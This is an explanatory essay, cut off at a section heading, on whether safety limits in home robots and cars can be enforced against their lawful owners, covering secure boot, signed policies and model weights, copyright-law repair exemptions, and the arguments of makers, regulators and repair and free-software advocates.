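# Which safety properties can be enforced against the legitimate owner of a robot

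## The robot, its owner and how software locks work

A safety property is something that should stay true of a machine, for example that a robot's arm never presses harder than a set force. A safeguard is the part, program, service or rule that keeps it true. Some buyers of robots and vehicles want the safeguards gone because a speed cap makes the machine slow, emissions controls reduce its power, or the robot refuses a request they consider reasonable. An owner here is the person who lawfully holds the machine and can open it, not a thief or someone attacking it over the internet. The question is which safety properties can still hold when the owner tries to remove the safeguards.

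Many attempts to enforce safety properties against a robot's owner rely on a digital lock, meaning any technical measure that stops the owner from reading or replacing the robot's software. Some people think makers should lock owners out of anything that bears on safety. Others would leave owners in control of what they have bought. Still others would build the safeguard into motors, mechanics or separate circuits, where the owner's software changes cannot affect it.

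### A home robot and a car

The example here is an invented robot that weighs 60 kg, has two arms and does chores around a house. Real machines of roughly this kind exist. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes 1X's NEO home robot, whose hands have touch sensing and force control. The invented robot has six safety properties.

- A force cap: the arms never press on anything with more than 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg suitcase.
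- A speed cap: the robot never travels faster than 1 metre per second, a slow walk. At that speed its 60 kg carry 30 joules of energy. At twice the speed they carry 120, because the energy grows with the square of the speed.
- An emergency stop: pressing a red button halts all movement at once.
- Refusal of harmful requests: the AI model that turns spoken requests into actions declines some of them, such as holding a person down.
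- Areas it must not enter, such as the nursery and the top of the stairs.
- A record of changes to its software, which nobody can erase.

These are implemented in different places. The two caps are numbers in a settings file. The stop is a button plus whatever connects it to the motors, the refusal is spread across the weights of a trained model, and the forbidden areas depend on a map and on the robot's estimate of its own position. An owner may have ordinary reasons for wanting any of them changed, such as needing the robot to lift a heavy pot or having turned a nursery into an office. But part of the risk falls on other people, including guests, children and whoever buys the robot second-hand.

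The second example is a car, which has similar limits but is regulated more closely, because a regulator approves it in a certified configuration, meaning the exact hardware and software that passed the tests.

### The owner as adversary

Ordinary computer security assumes that a computer's users mean no harm and that attackers are outsiders. *Software Protection* (Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues, 2011) describes attacks by a trusted user, which researchers call "man-at-the-end" attacks. Such a user may tamper with the software, study it to extract its secrets, or copy it. Of these, tampering is the threat to a robot's safeguards, though an owner will often have to study the software first.

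The owner starts with the whole machine on a workbench, while a remote attacker may start with only a login page, where the operator can watch the traffic and block an account after ten wrong guesses. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) lists simulators, debuggers and disassemblers among the tools that attackers with such access use in their own labs. It concludes that a program under attack cannot rely on other services running on the same device, because the attacker controls those too, so the defender can use only what is inside the protected program and what runs on a remote server.

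The owner also has the advantage of time. The maker settles much of the defence before the sale, but the machine may then stay in use for a decade, and nobody counts the owner's failed attempts to get past the lock. A single success can be enough, and other owners can reuse the method. Suppose finding a way past a lock takes $50,000 of skilled work and 10,000 owners then use the published result. The discovery costs $5 per robot, plus the effort of copying it.

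The owner is both the maker's customer and the adversary. A maker can shut an intruder out completely, but it has to let an owner change the battery, install updates and get repairs done, and a lock that misfires harms someone who paid for the machine. Much of the early research concerned pirated games and media, where the vendor bore the loss. Ahmadvand, Pretschner and Kelbert also include other end users among the possible victims in *A Taxonomy of Software Integrity Protection Techniques*. With a robot, the victim may be the owner or a person standing next to it.

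Falcarin and colleagues expected no software, however well protected, to stay intact for long in such hands. They called the general problem impossible to solve, citing a 2001 paper in which Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can turn every program into a form that still runs but reveals nothing beyond its outputs. That proof is about secrecy, and a force cap need not be secret. The maker needs to stop the owner from changing the cap, which is a different requirement that hardware can help meet.

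### Secure boot, step by step

Secure boot is a start-up process in which each piece of software checks the maker's signature on the next before running it. It depends on two mathematical tools. The first is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest. NIST, the US standards institute, calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same digest, and any change to a file will almost certainly change its digest.

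The second is the digital signature. The signer keeps a private key and gives out a matching public key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, while anyone with the public key can check it. The robot's maker keeps its private key secret and can safely put the public key in every robot it sells.

Start-up begins with code fixed in the chip. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, a guide to the Jetson Thor and Orin computers that the company sells for robots and similar machines, calls this code the root of trust. A hardware root of trust also includes unchangeable key material in the chip, and all later checks start from it. No update can alter the code, even to fix a mistake in it.

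The key material sits in fuses, bits of memory that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. In an example from NVIDIA's guide, a fuse value of 1 (binary 001) can become 3 (011) or 5 (101) but not 4 (100), which would require clearing the last bit. The robot maker generates its own keys and burns a digest of the public ones into the fuses. Jetson Thor takes up to sixteen keys, and its fuses hold a single 512-bit digest computed from the digests of all sixteen. The maker can revoke the first fifteen, so if one of those private keys leaks, it can revoke that key and sign with another. Burning one more fuse then blocks nearly all later writing to the fuses. The maker chooses whether to do any of this, and if it leaves the fuses blank, even a robot with an excellent chip will start whatever software its owner installs.

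From the fuses onward, each stage checks the next. Trusted Firmware-A's *Trusted Board Boot* describes the sequence in a reference design for Arm processors. The fixed code loads a certificate, a small signed file containing a public key and the expected digest of the next program. It verifies the certificate, hashes the public key and compares the result with the value stored in the hardware. If the two match, it loads the next program, hashes it and compares the result with the digest in the certificate. It hands over control only if these also match, and the new program then checks the ones that follow in much the same way. A failure at any step halts the system. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* describes similar checks in the company's DRIVE AGX Xavier car computer, where the boot code first compares the public key with the fuses and then verifies the signature.

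The chain does not automatically extend to the software that moves the arms. On the Jetson computers, the part anchored in the fuses ends at the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, and a separate set of keys takes over from there. If the maker stops at the bootloader, the program with the force cap can still be replaced. Google's phone software has a longer chain, which Android's *Verified Boot* describes as running from the hardware through the bootloader to the system itself. The system is too large to check all at once, so the phone uses a tree of digests. Android's *Use Verified Boot* explains that the phone hashes the data in pieces, then hashes the digests, up to a single root digest that the maker has signed, and checks the data as it reads them.

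Blocking old software takes a separate check, because the signature on a release stays valid after someone finds a flaw in it. Android phones therefore record the newest version they have run in tamper-evident storage and will not start an older one. Phones that keep two copies of the system update this record only after the new copy has started successfully, according to Android's *Boot flow*. Otherwise a failed update would leave the phone with nothing it could start. The same check in the home robot would stop its owner from going back to a release from before the maker lowered the speed cap.

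The last step is to close the debug ports, the connections through which engineers read and change memory during development. An open port can let someone bypass all the checks above. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, advises makers to disable these ports in finished products, preferably in hardware with fuses, and warns that removing the connectors from the circuit board is not enough. The European standard for connected consumer devices, EN 303 645, is less strict. Under the provision that the test laboratory Kiwa quotes, a physically accessible debug port "shall be disabled in software".

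### Why one changed byte stops the robot

Suppose the robot's settings file contains the line "max_force = 100" and the owner changes the 1 to a 9, raising the cap to 900 newtons. In the usual text encoding, these two characters are 00110001 and 00111001, so the edit changes a single bit. At the next start, the checking program hashes the file and gets a digest beginning, say, b05a. The certificate lists the digest of the maker's version, which begins 7c1e. Because the two differ, start-up stops.

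The owner could write the new digest into the certificate, but the certificate would then no longer match its signature. Only the maker's private key can produce a new signature that the robot will accept. If the owner signs the certificate with their own key, the signature is valid, but that key's digest doesn't match the one in the fuses, and the fuses can't be reset. The owner would need a flaw in the lock or a leaked key, and owners of other products have found both.

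The designer chooses whether a program halts when it detects that someone has modified it, and this choice needs more thought for a robot than for a phone. According to Falcarin and colleagues, the program can also respond in other ways, such as repairing itself, continuing with deliberately wrong results, or alerting the vendor. Wrong results may be a fair penalty in a pirated game, but they are a hazard in a 60 kg machine with arms. When an Android phone finds corrupted data while running, the recommended response is an immediate restart, which would be dangerous for a robot lifting a pan of boiling water.

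### Signed policies, and what a signature proves

The settings file in that example is a signed policy, a file of rules, limits or model weights that the machine accepts only with the maker's valid signature. It is verified through the same chain of trust as the programs. In Trusted Firmware-A's design, the certificates contain digests of both configuration files and software, so a limit in such a file is as hard to alter as the code that reads it. A maker can also build a public key into a verified program, which uses the key to check policy files as it loads them. This lets the maker correct a list of forbidden areas without reissuing the whole system.

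The second arrangement can be no more reliable than the program that does the checking. ROS 2, an open-source framework for robot software, has a narrow form of signed policy. One file sets protection rules for communication across the whole system, another sets what a particular group of programs may do, and a signing authority signs both. The feature is off by default. Even when it is on, a wrongly configured program still starts without protection unless a second setting demands strict enforcement. Both are ordinary settings on the robot's computer, which is reasonable when the operator wants the protection. If the owner doesn't want it, the policy holds only if the boot chain also covers the program that checks it and the two settings that control it.

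Model weights raise the same issue on a larger scale. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format in which one signature covers a list of all the files in a model, each identified by its digest. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) suggests repeating the check just before loading the weights from disk into memory, and using separate digests for portions of a file when a model is extremely large.

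All of this work assumes a recipient who wants to know whether a model is genuine, and the coalition lets that recipient decide whose signatures to accept. In a home robot, the recipient is the owner, who may have swapped the weights. The check then has to run whether or not the owner wants it to, which again depends on the fuses.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key issued the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the file makes the robot behave safely. If an engineer types 1000 instead of 100 and the maker signs the file, every robot will accept a force cap ten times too high and reject the owner's correction. The coalition says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on its training and data. A signer can attach a claim, such as that the model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests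 in a test, but the signature proves only who made the claim. NIST similarly warns that a product that conforms to its standard may still be part of an insecure system.

### Preventing a change, making it costly, making it visible

These mechanisms do not determine whose key goes into the fuses. Trusted Firmware-A lets key ownership vary between products and offers designs with two or three independent roots of trust for companies that do not want to share keys. Android's *Device state* explains that Google's Pixel phones let the user add a key, and then start software signed with either the maker's key or the user's. The user can also remove the software lock entirely, which wipes the phone's personal data and allows unsigned systems to run.

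The same parts can therefore serve different aims, which the phrase "tamper-proof" tends to blur. NIST describes signatures as a way to detect unauthorized changes, and a signature alone can't prevent them. In the example above, the owner's edit did reach the robot's storage, which now holds a 9. The boot code kept the edit from taking effect by stopping when the digests differed. Android blocks startup in some cases and only warns the user in others. A phone that finds no valid system shows a red screen and does not start. An unlocked phone shows an orange warning for ten seconds at every start and then continues, and a phone running software signed with the user's own key does the same with a yellow warning. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) likewise treats protecting a machine against unauthorized changes, detecting them and recovering from them as separate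 tasks.

Basile and colleagues describe practical software protection as a way to delay attackers and deter some of them, by making attacks more expensive and less rewarding, rather than to prevent attacks entirely. Some cryptographic techniques offer much stronger guarantees but slow programs down by orders of magnitude. Whether a given cost is high enough depends on who has to pay it and what they stand to gain. The $50,000 in the earlier example would deter any single household from looking for a way past the lock, but not from using instructions it had found online. A car owner who wants more engine power may spend more than a robot owner who wants the dishes done faster.

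The value of visibility depends mainly on who gets to look. The person who unlocked the phone learns nothing new from the orange screen, but a later buyer might. According to Android's documentation, someone who buys a used development phone and locks it again should be able to trust, if no warning appears, that the phone is in the state its manufacturer produced. The robot's change record would similarly let a repairer, an insurer or the next owner find out that the arm's 100-newton cap had been changed, though it would not enforce the cap. The maker could find out the same through remote attestation, in which the robot sends the maker's server a signed report of what software it is running. An owner who wants to sell the robot at full price has a motive to erase the change from the record first, so the record also needs a lock that prevents tampering rather than just revealing it.

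## The case for locking the owner out

Carmakers and medical device makers have presented much of their case for digital locks in filings on US copyright law. Section 1201 of that law, which Congress passed in 1998, generally forbids bypassing a digital lock on a copyrighted work, including a machine's software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. The current ones let people bypass locks to repair medical devices and to diagnose, repair or modify cars. A new round began in June 2026, and both industries raised objections.

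Gayed reports in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026) that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, expressed concerns about renewing the vehicle exemption. AdvaMed, the trade association for medical device makers, opposed renewing the medical exemption, as did Philips North America and a coalition of film, music and video game associations. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) lists the medical exemption as the only one that will not get a quick renewal.

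AdvaMed's claims in this round are mostly about what a hospital has bought. Gayed reports that it filed sworn declarations from device executives and argued that "System Servicing/Diagnostic Software" and maintenance documents are separate works from "Clinical Operation Software". Different locks protect them, and manufacturers license and sell the servicing materials separately. The maker of the home robot could similarly say that its customer bought the program that moves the arms, but not the calibration program that technicians use to set the force cap. That argument would be just as strong for a machine that couldn't hurt anyone. It also faces a September 2026 ruling, reported in Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*, that using such software for repair is fair use, which copyright law permits without the copyright holder's consent.

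The safety case rests on five other arguments, which device makers have made partly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and partly to state legislators.

### Bystanders and later buyers

An owner may choose to accept the risk of raising a robot's force cap to 900 newtons, but guests and second-hand buyers haven't agreed to that risk and usually can't tell that the cap was raised. If nobody may impose a serious, hidden risk on others without their agreement, and only a lock reliably keeps owners from doing so, then the maker should lock the cap.

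Hospitals are a clear case because patients are exposed to the risks of scanners that the hospital owns. AdvaMed (2024) told the FTC that applying "right to repair" policies to medical devices would create new and unnecessary risks, including to the safety of patients and operators. Boston Dynamics acknowledges a similar problem in its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), which warn against using the four-legged robot near children or others who may not appreciate the hazards, except as the robot's documentation provides.

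The most direct reply is that the owner is already responsible for what the machine does. Shannon, in *Section 1201 Medical-Device Petition*, argues that an equipment owner must put the device into safe and lawful operation, so the people doing that work need its software functions and calibration procedures. A lock on every setting would also stop a careful owner from lowering the robot's force cap to 60 newtons before a toddler comes to stay.

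The argument depends on owners making dangerous changes that hurt people. AdvaMed (2026) told Rhode Island legislators that devices repaired by unauthorized third parties had been involved in 40 deaths and 294 serious injuries, among more than 4,300 adverse events in a 2018 report by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA draws a much weaker conclusion from that report. In a 2021 letter attached to FDA's *Proposed Renewal of 17 U.S.C. 1201 Exemption* (2024), it says that the evidence was insufficient to show whether there was a widespread public health concern, and that many independent servicers, like many manufacturers, do high-quality work. The count of events means little without the total number of repairs and the same figures for the manufacturers' own technicians. It also covers repairs, not changes to safety limits, such as an owner raising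 a robot's force cap.

### The configuration the regulator approved

A regulator's approval is evidence about the configuration it examined. Once someone changes that configuration, nobody knows whether the machine would still pass, and few owners can repeat the tests. If people rely on the approval for their safety, only someone who answers to the regulator should change the machine.

Changing one safeguard can also invalidate the test of another. Suppose the home robot's emergency stop slows it by 2 metres per second every second. From the capped speed of 1 metre per second, the robot stops within 25 centimetres. From 2 metres per second it needs 1 metre, because stopping distance, like energy, grows with the square of the speed. Raising the speed cap therefore makes the emergency stop less effective, even if the owner leaves the stop itself unchanged.

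AdvaMed, a trade group for medical device makers, points out that the FDA regulates devices throughout their lifecycle, and complains that independent repairers do not have to meet the same standards as manufacturers. In an interview with Carey in *Right to repair standoff continues*, AdvaMed's representatives asked for "consistent standards and procedures" for repair.

The FDA accepts part of the argument. It supports letting people get past a lock to diagnose, maintain or repair a medical device, but not to make modifications that may significantly change its performance, safety specifications or intended use. In 2021 it warned that an exemption covering such modifications could raise safety and effectiveness concerns and might trigger the rules on marketing authorization. On the home robot, fitting a new arm motor and calibrating it so that the arm again stops at 100 newtons would be a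 repair, while raising the cap to 900 newtons would be a modification. The vehicle exemption covers modification as well as repair, so it is wider than the one the FDA supports for medical devices.

Repairers can reply that a lock that blocks a repair keeps the machine out of its approved condition. The FDA calls the ability to restore devices to their specifications critical to their continued safe use. Gayed quotes Trimedx, a servicing company, describing a case in which locks forced it to choose between the manufacturer's service "at inflated costs" and a device that did not work. That is one company's account, and AdvaMed said in 2024 that it had seen no concrete evidence of imaging devices going unrepaired during the COVID-19 pandemic.

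The argument also works only if there is an approved configuration to preserve, which is clearer for a car than for a robot. For customers in the EU and the UK, Boston Dynamics classes a purchased Spot arm as "partly completed machinery", a legal category for equipment that someone still has to build into a finished machine. When the customer decides the final configuration, the maker's lock can preserve only the part the maker supplied.

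### Thieves and remote attackers

One argument for locking the owner out is that the maker can't otherwise keep strangers out. The robot's start-up checks give the same result whether an altered file came from the owner, a burglar or a remote attacker. If the maker lets unsigned software run so that the owner can change the force cap, anyone else who can write to the robot's storage can change it too.

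Attacks by strangers are a concern. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the CIIRC institute at the Czech Technical University, describes a publicly listed flaw that exposes several robots from the Chinese maker Unitree to commands sent over Bluetooth. It adds that nobody has yet independently reproduced the risk at scale across all firmware versions. Medical device makers have also linked repair to security risks. Robert Kerwin, counsel for an association of independent servicers, recounts that AdvaMed and another industry group told the Copyright Office that the repair exemption directly conflicted with federal cybersecurity policy.

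The FDA disagreed, writing in 2021 and again in 2024 that bypassing locks solely for repair would not "necessarily and materially" endanger medical devices through weaker cybersecurity. It also noted that servicers may be well placed to find and fix security flaws. A more technical reply is that a lock can accept the owner's key and still refuse everyone else's, as on Google's Pixel phones.

Whether the argument works for robots depends on whether a maker can limit changes to someone who is physically present and has the owner's key, and on how attackers get in. Secure boot blocks altered software, but it doesn't catch flaws in software the maker has signed. CIIRC says that the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog, reportedly included a backdoor for remote control. A lock on such a robot would stop the owner from removing the backdoor.

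### Blame and lawsuits

When a modified robot breaks a visitor's wrist, the visitor may sue the maker, news reports will mention the brand, and the maker may be unable to prove what the owner changed. If a company should not have to pay for harm that someone else caused, and it can't reliably determine the cause afterwards, it should be free to prevent the modification.

Robot makers write their terms with such disputes in mind. Unitree prohibits "unauthorized disassembly, modification and informal maintenance" of its robot dogs and accepts no responsibility for any resulting damage. Legit's *Izjava o omejitvi odgovornosti in varnostna navodila*, a set of safety instructions for Unitree humanoids from a Slovenian reseller, says that the manufacturer is not liable for damage from unauthorized modifications. But a disclaimer is part of an agreement with the buyer. Under Hello Robot's *Terms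 of Sale*, for example, customers agree to the terms by making a purchase. The visitor with the broken wrist was not a buyer and had not agreed to any terms, so a maker might want a lock as well as a disclaimer.

A change log that the owner cannot erase would address much of this worry, since it would let the maker show who raised the cap without preventing anyone from raising it. Control may also weaken the maker's defense in court, because a company that decides what software a robot can run for ten years will find it harder to argue that it had no control over the robot.

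The factual question is how often courts make manufacturers pay for changes that owners made. Makers also have a commercial reason to want locks, since a company that sells servicing separately earns more when nobody else can do it. AdvaMed (2024) told the FTC that evidence of unfairness or deception was lacking. On cars, the Justice Department and the FTC have taken the other side. CollisionWeek's *U.S. Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Support Renewing and Expanding Copyright* (2024) reports that they backed the vehicle exemptions and wanted them to cover the operational data needed for repairs. The commercial motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it gives makers a reason to lock parts that have little to do with safety.

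### A lock that stops most people

Makers can reasonably argue that a software lock may prevent most injuries from altered robots, even though determined experts often defeat such locks. The number of injuries depends on how many robots people alter, and most owners give up at a modest obstacle.

Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 robots, and 5,000 owners would raise the force cap if it were an option in a menu. Suppose also that each altered robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone in a given year. Without a lock, the altered robots cause about five injuries a year. If a lock stops 95 per cent of those owners, 250 altered robots remain, and they cause about one injury every four years.

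The law strengthens the effect. As long as section 1201 forbids circumvention, a repair shop with a reputation to protect has a reason to refuse the job, even if its staff know how to do it. An exemption removes that reason, so it matters to makers even though it leaves the lock unchanged.

One objection is that a lock stops most people only until somebody publishes an easy way past it. If 2,000 of the 5,000 owners use the published method, the robots cause two injuries a year instead of five. But the owners who persist may be those who wanted the most extreme changes. If they would have accounted for four of the original five injuries, the lock prevents only one, while the other 95,000 owners, who never wanted to raise the cap, may still pay more for repairs. So the argument depends on how long locks hold, how easily people can copy a break, and whether the most determined owners are also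 the most dangerous.

### What robot makers tell their buyers

In their public statements, some robot makers only ask users not to make dangerous modifications. Unitree's page for its R1 humanoid says, "We kindly request that all users refrain from making any dangerous modifications", which leaves the buyer to judge which ones are dangerous. Unitree (2025) uses the same words in a brochure for the larger G1, and also warns that the robot is extremely powerful and asks users to keep a safe distance.

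The same companies invite some kinds of modification. The G1 brochure refers readers to a "secondary development manual", and many buyers of such robots are researchers who want to write their own software. The *R1 User Manual* from MyBotShop, a reseller, says users should avoid dangerous modifications, while its *Unitree R1 · Lightweight Humanoid* advertises the robot as "fully customizable" with open control interfaces. The two positions are compatible if the maker locks a few safeguards and leaves the rest open, but a request to avoid dangerous modifications doesn't show whether it has done so.

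Under Neato Robotics' *End-User License Agreement* for a robot vacuum cleaner, the owner agrees not to modify, disassemble or reverse engineer the software. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) state that safe use depends on the buyer's compliance with the documentation, as does the 2023 lease. A maker that relies on a promise has to find out that a customer broke it and then decide whether to go to court over one robot. Someone who buys that robot second-hand has made no promise to the maker.

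A maker can avoid part of the dispute by retaining ownership of the robot. Boston Dynamics leases Spot as well as selling it, and 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* allow either a purchase or a subscription. Under a subscription the robot would normally remain the company's property, so a customer who raised its force cap would be altering someone else's machine.

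## The case for the owner's control

A household that buys its robot outright is altering its own machine when it changes the force cap. Many free-software advocates and digital-rights campaigners think the owner should therefore decide what software the robot runs. Repair groups make a narrower claim. Kyle Wiens, chief executive of iFixit, which publishes repair guides and sells parts and tools, told Maryland legislators, "If you buy it, you should be able to fix it."

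In *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, the writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow (2012) rests the broader claim on property and human rights. On property, he argues that buyers may do what they like with their purchases, even if this costs the seller money. On human rights, he argues that people now ride inside computers, such as cars, and carry others inside their bodies, such as hearing implants, so a computer that overrides its owner gives somebody else power over that person. He imagines a government paying for implants on condition that they block "extremist" language.

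Ownership is a reason to let people control their robots, but it does not settle the question. Doctorow appeals to the first sale doctrine, but in US copyright law that doctrine mainly lets the buyer of a copy resell or lend it. He also points out that landlords cannot enter a tenant's home without notice, so ownership does not give unlimited power over the people the property affects. The maker must justify locking the force cap on a robot someone else owns, but some justifications may be good enough.

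### A computer that runs every program but one

Doctorow (2011), in *The Coming War on General Computation*, argues that lawmakers can't restrict a computer the way they restrict a car, which is still a car after they ban hands-free phones from it. A general-purpose computer can run any program that someone writes for it, and nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those a regulator fears. Devices sold as limited "appliances" are complete computers with an extra program that watches the owner and intervenes, which Doctorow calls spyware. His example is Sony, which put software on 6 million music CDs that hid itself and stopped buyers' computers from reading the sound files.

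This description partly fits the home robot, whose force cap is only a number that the lock keeps the owner from changing. But Doctorow also predicts that such locks will fail as copy protection did, and that comparison is weaker. A protected film has to come with a key that unlocks it, so the protection fails once someone extracts the key. Secure boot leaves no such secret key in the robot, because the maker keeps the private key.

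### When the maker is the danger

A lock lets whoever holds the maker's private key decide what software the robot runs. If a thief steals that key and can reach the update system, 100,000 robots may accept the thief's software, whereas an owner who unlocks a robot changes only that one. Doctorow describes a case in Greece, where telephone equipment contained wiretapping functions that Greek law did not require. Around 2004, an unknown party switched them on, collected private communications and switched them off again.

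A maker can also use its control as leverage in a dispute. By Doctorow's account, a 314-car robotic parking garage in Hoboken, New Jersey, locked up in 2006 with the cars inside until its owners paid a software bill they disputed. Other makers lose interest or go out of business. In May 2026, iFixit objected to Amazon's plan to bar pre-2012 Kindle readers from its store. Abandoning a home robot would be more serious, because if its maker went bankrupt and nobody took over the signing key, no one could issue a fix for a fault in the arms.

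These dangers have different causes. The garage owners' trouble came from software that could shut the machine down over a bill, but a maker can lock a robot's force cap without being able to shut the robot down. When the maker has disappeared, the lock itself causes the owner's problem.

Doctorow would keep secure boot but let the owner choose the keys. Most personal computers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that can help check software as the computer starts. Under what he calls "lockdown", the chip comes with a list of approved signers, and only software they have signed will run. Under what he calls "certainty", the owner writes the list, the chip reports who signed each program, and the owner decides what to do about it. He complained in 2012 that Android let people run any code but could not check it before start-up. Google's Pixel phones now come close to what he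 wanted, because they verify software against a key the user has added.

An owner's key on the home robot could likewise keep strangers out if the owner protected the key. But it would not stop the owner from raising the force cap from 100 newtons to 900.

### Safety as a pretext

Repair groups suspect that many makers cite safety to protect their repair business. In a 2021 report to Congress, the FTC found "scant evidence to support manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions". According to *FTC Report Slams OEM Restrictions on Repair*, an article in the advocates' newsletter Fight to Repair, manufacturers gave the agency no evidence on the safety of repairs by individual owners. Carrier (2023), in a law review article on competition law, also concludes that FTC and FDA inquiries cast doubt on the safety rationale.

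The commercial motive is easy to see in cars. iFixit's *Your Car Is a Smartphone with Wheels* describes how a carmaker can send a car's fault reports straight to its dealers, while independent shops get the information late, get only part of it, or have to pay for it. It compares this with the tractor maker John Deere's control of repair information. Makers also use parts pairing, software that prevents a replacement part from working fully until the maker approves it. Wiens (2026) told Rhode Island legislators that the practice had spread to washing machines and chainsaws. A safety case is easier to imagine for chainsaws than for washing machines. *Ford's CEO Doesn't Want You Fixing Your New Bronco* (Feder, 2026) reports that executives continue to make the safety argument. The repair side has a commercial interest too, since iFixit sells parts and tools.

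The FTC's finding is weaker than some advocates suggest. It rests mainly on public comments and submitted research, and a lack of evidence that repairs are dangerous doesn't prove that they are safe. For instance, the agency found no evidence that independent shops were more or less likely than authorized ones to misuse customer data. The finding also concerns repair, not changes to safety limits such as a force cap.

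A better way to detect a pretext is to compare what a maker locks with what could hurt someone. If the home robot rejects an unapproved battery cover but leaves its force cap in an open menu, safety is a poor explanation for the lock. The Texas Legislature's *Diagnosis, Maintenance, and Repair of Certain Digital Electronic Equipment* (2025), a law that took effect in September 2026, lets a maker withhold parts, tools and manuals for repairs that could threaten life or health, but only if the maker provides "physical evidence of the threat".

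### Finding faults and fixing them

Locks can also hide the faults that make a machine unsafe. Software Freedom Conservancy, a US non-profit that supports free and open-source software, wants to renew an exemption for good-faith security research. Its *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026) says that encrypted firmware and developer passwords keep researchers from investigating privacy flaws and owners from correcting them on their own devices.

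However, a maker can let people read its software without letting them replace it, because signing a program protects it from changes without hiding it the way encryption does. The home robot's maker could publish all its firmware and still block altered copies from running. Outsiders could then look for backdoors like the one reported in Unitree's Go1, but an owner who learned of one would have to wait for the maker to remove it. The need for research is therefore a reason to make software readable, but letting owners replace it requires the further argument that they shouldn't have to depend on the maker for a fix.

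Repairers also give examples of locks that interfere with safety. iFixit's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026) describes a technician who replaces a failed sensor in a patient monitor. The technician may need restricted software to calibrate the sensor and run the required tests, so the lock can keep the technician from confirming that the repair worked. Powered wheelchairs raise a similar problem because a user may be stranded when the chair breaks down. iFixit's *Double Trouble for Repair Monopolies* reports that Washington State now requires wheelchair makers to provide firmware, which companies have often used to lock out independent repair.

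Doctorow adds an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that people close to a decision often know things that a distant planner can't. A robot's programmers don't know that the kitchen tiles are slippery or that a grandparent who visits on Sundays is slow to step aside. The owner does, and might want the robot to move at half its normal speed. But the owner may know much less than the programmers about how the robot's arms behave at higher force, so local knowledge better supports letting owners tighten limits than letting them remove limits.

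### What GPL version 3 requires

Free-software advocates have written part of their position into a licence. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) lets anyone use, change and share a program, provided they pass the same freedoms on. The Foundation objected to devices that accept new software from the manufacturer but refuse changed versions from the user. Section 6 therefore requires companies that sell consumer products containing a program under this licence to supply "Installation Information" along with the source code. This means any keys, procedures or other information needed to install and run a changed version on that product. The information must be enough to ensure that nothing blocks or interferes with the changed program solely because someone changed it.

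Suppose the home robot's walking program is under this licence. The maker has to give each buyer a way to install a modified version, and it can't program the robot to stand still merely because it detects the modification. The same duty applies if the maker leases the robot for a fixed term. But if the force cap belongs to a separate program under another licence, the maker may keep that program locked.

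The clause has several exceptions, and the Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Third Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) explains most of them:

- It applies to goods normally used by households and to anything sold for building into a home. Some companies and governments had told the foundation that they preferred systems outside their own control.
- It does not apply if nobody, including the maker, can install changed software, for example because the program is in read-only memory.
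- The maker owes no support, warranty or updates for software that the user has changed.
- A network may refuse a modified device if the modification harms the network or breaks its communication rules.

The read-only exception matters most for safeguards. The foundation objects when a maker can change a program but prevents the owner from doing so. A maker could store the force cap in memory that nobody can rewrite and still comply. But the maker then couldn't correct the cap with an update, so fixing a cap mistakenly set to 1000 would require replacing the chip.

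The foundation also considered covering medical implants. It decided against this because there might be legitimate safety rules on "inexpert and reckless modifications", although it planned to campaign for implants that users could modify. It thus left room for regulators where a mistake could kill, even though it calls technical barriers to modification wrong in all circumstances.

### Repairing and modifying

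Repair groups and free-software groups often work together. In 2021, iFixit and the Repair Association joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in a court brief supporting the Massachusetts attorney general, whom carmakers had sued (iFixit, 2021). The demands of repair groups and free-software groups differ most on safeguards.

The Repair Association's *2025 Legislative Template for Digital Right to Repair* (2024), a model law for US states, would require makers to supply the manuals, parts and tools needed for diagnosis, maintenance and repair. It would ban parts pairing that blocks repairs, but makers would not have to sell anything that is illegal to use. The Texas law explicitly limits repair to restoring equipment to full working order, and excludes modifications that "alter the originally intended functioning". Makers don't have to supply tools for modifying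 equipment or for overriding its security locks.

The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026) goes further, calling for "the right to hack for all". It presents the exemption process as a way to win back people's right to get past the locks on their devices.

Only a right to modify would cover raising the home robot's force cap, and only that right would clearly cover lowering it for a toddler's visit, because both change the robot's intended functioning. A maker can therefore lock the cap without violating a right to repair, as long as it supplies a tool that restores the original setting after a repair. A right to repair gives little help to owners who want a lower cap than the maker set.

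Repair groups are extending their claim to more dangerous machines. The Repair Association's *Right to Repair Legislation* describes a 2027 template that drops the 2025 version's exclusions for motor vehicles and medical devices. The association also defends changing firmware to improve security, so the two groups are not entirely distinct.

### People who don't own the robot

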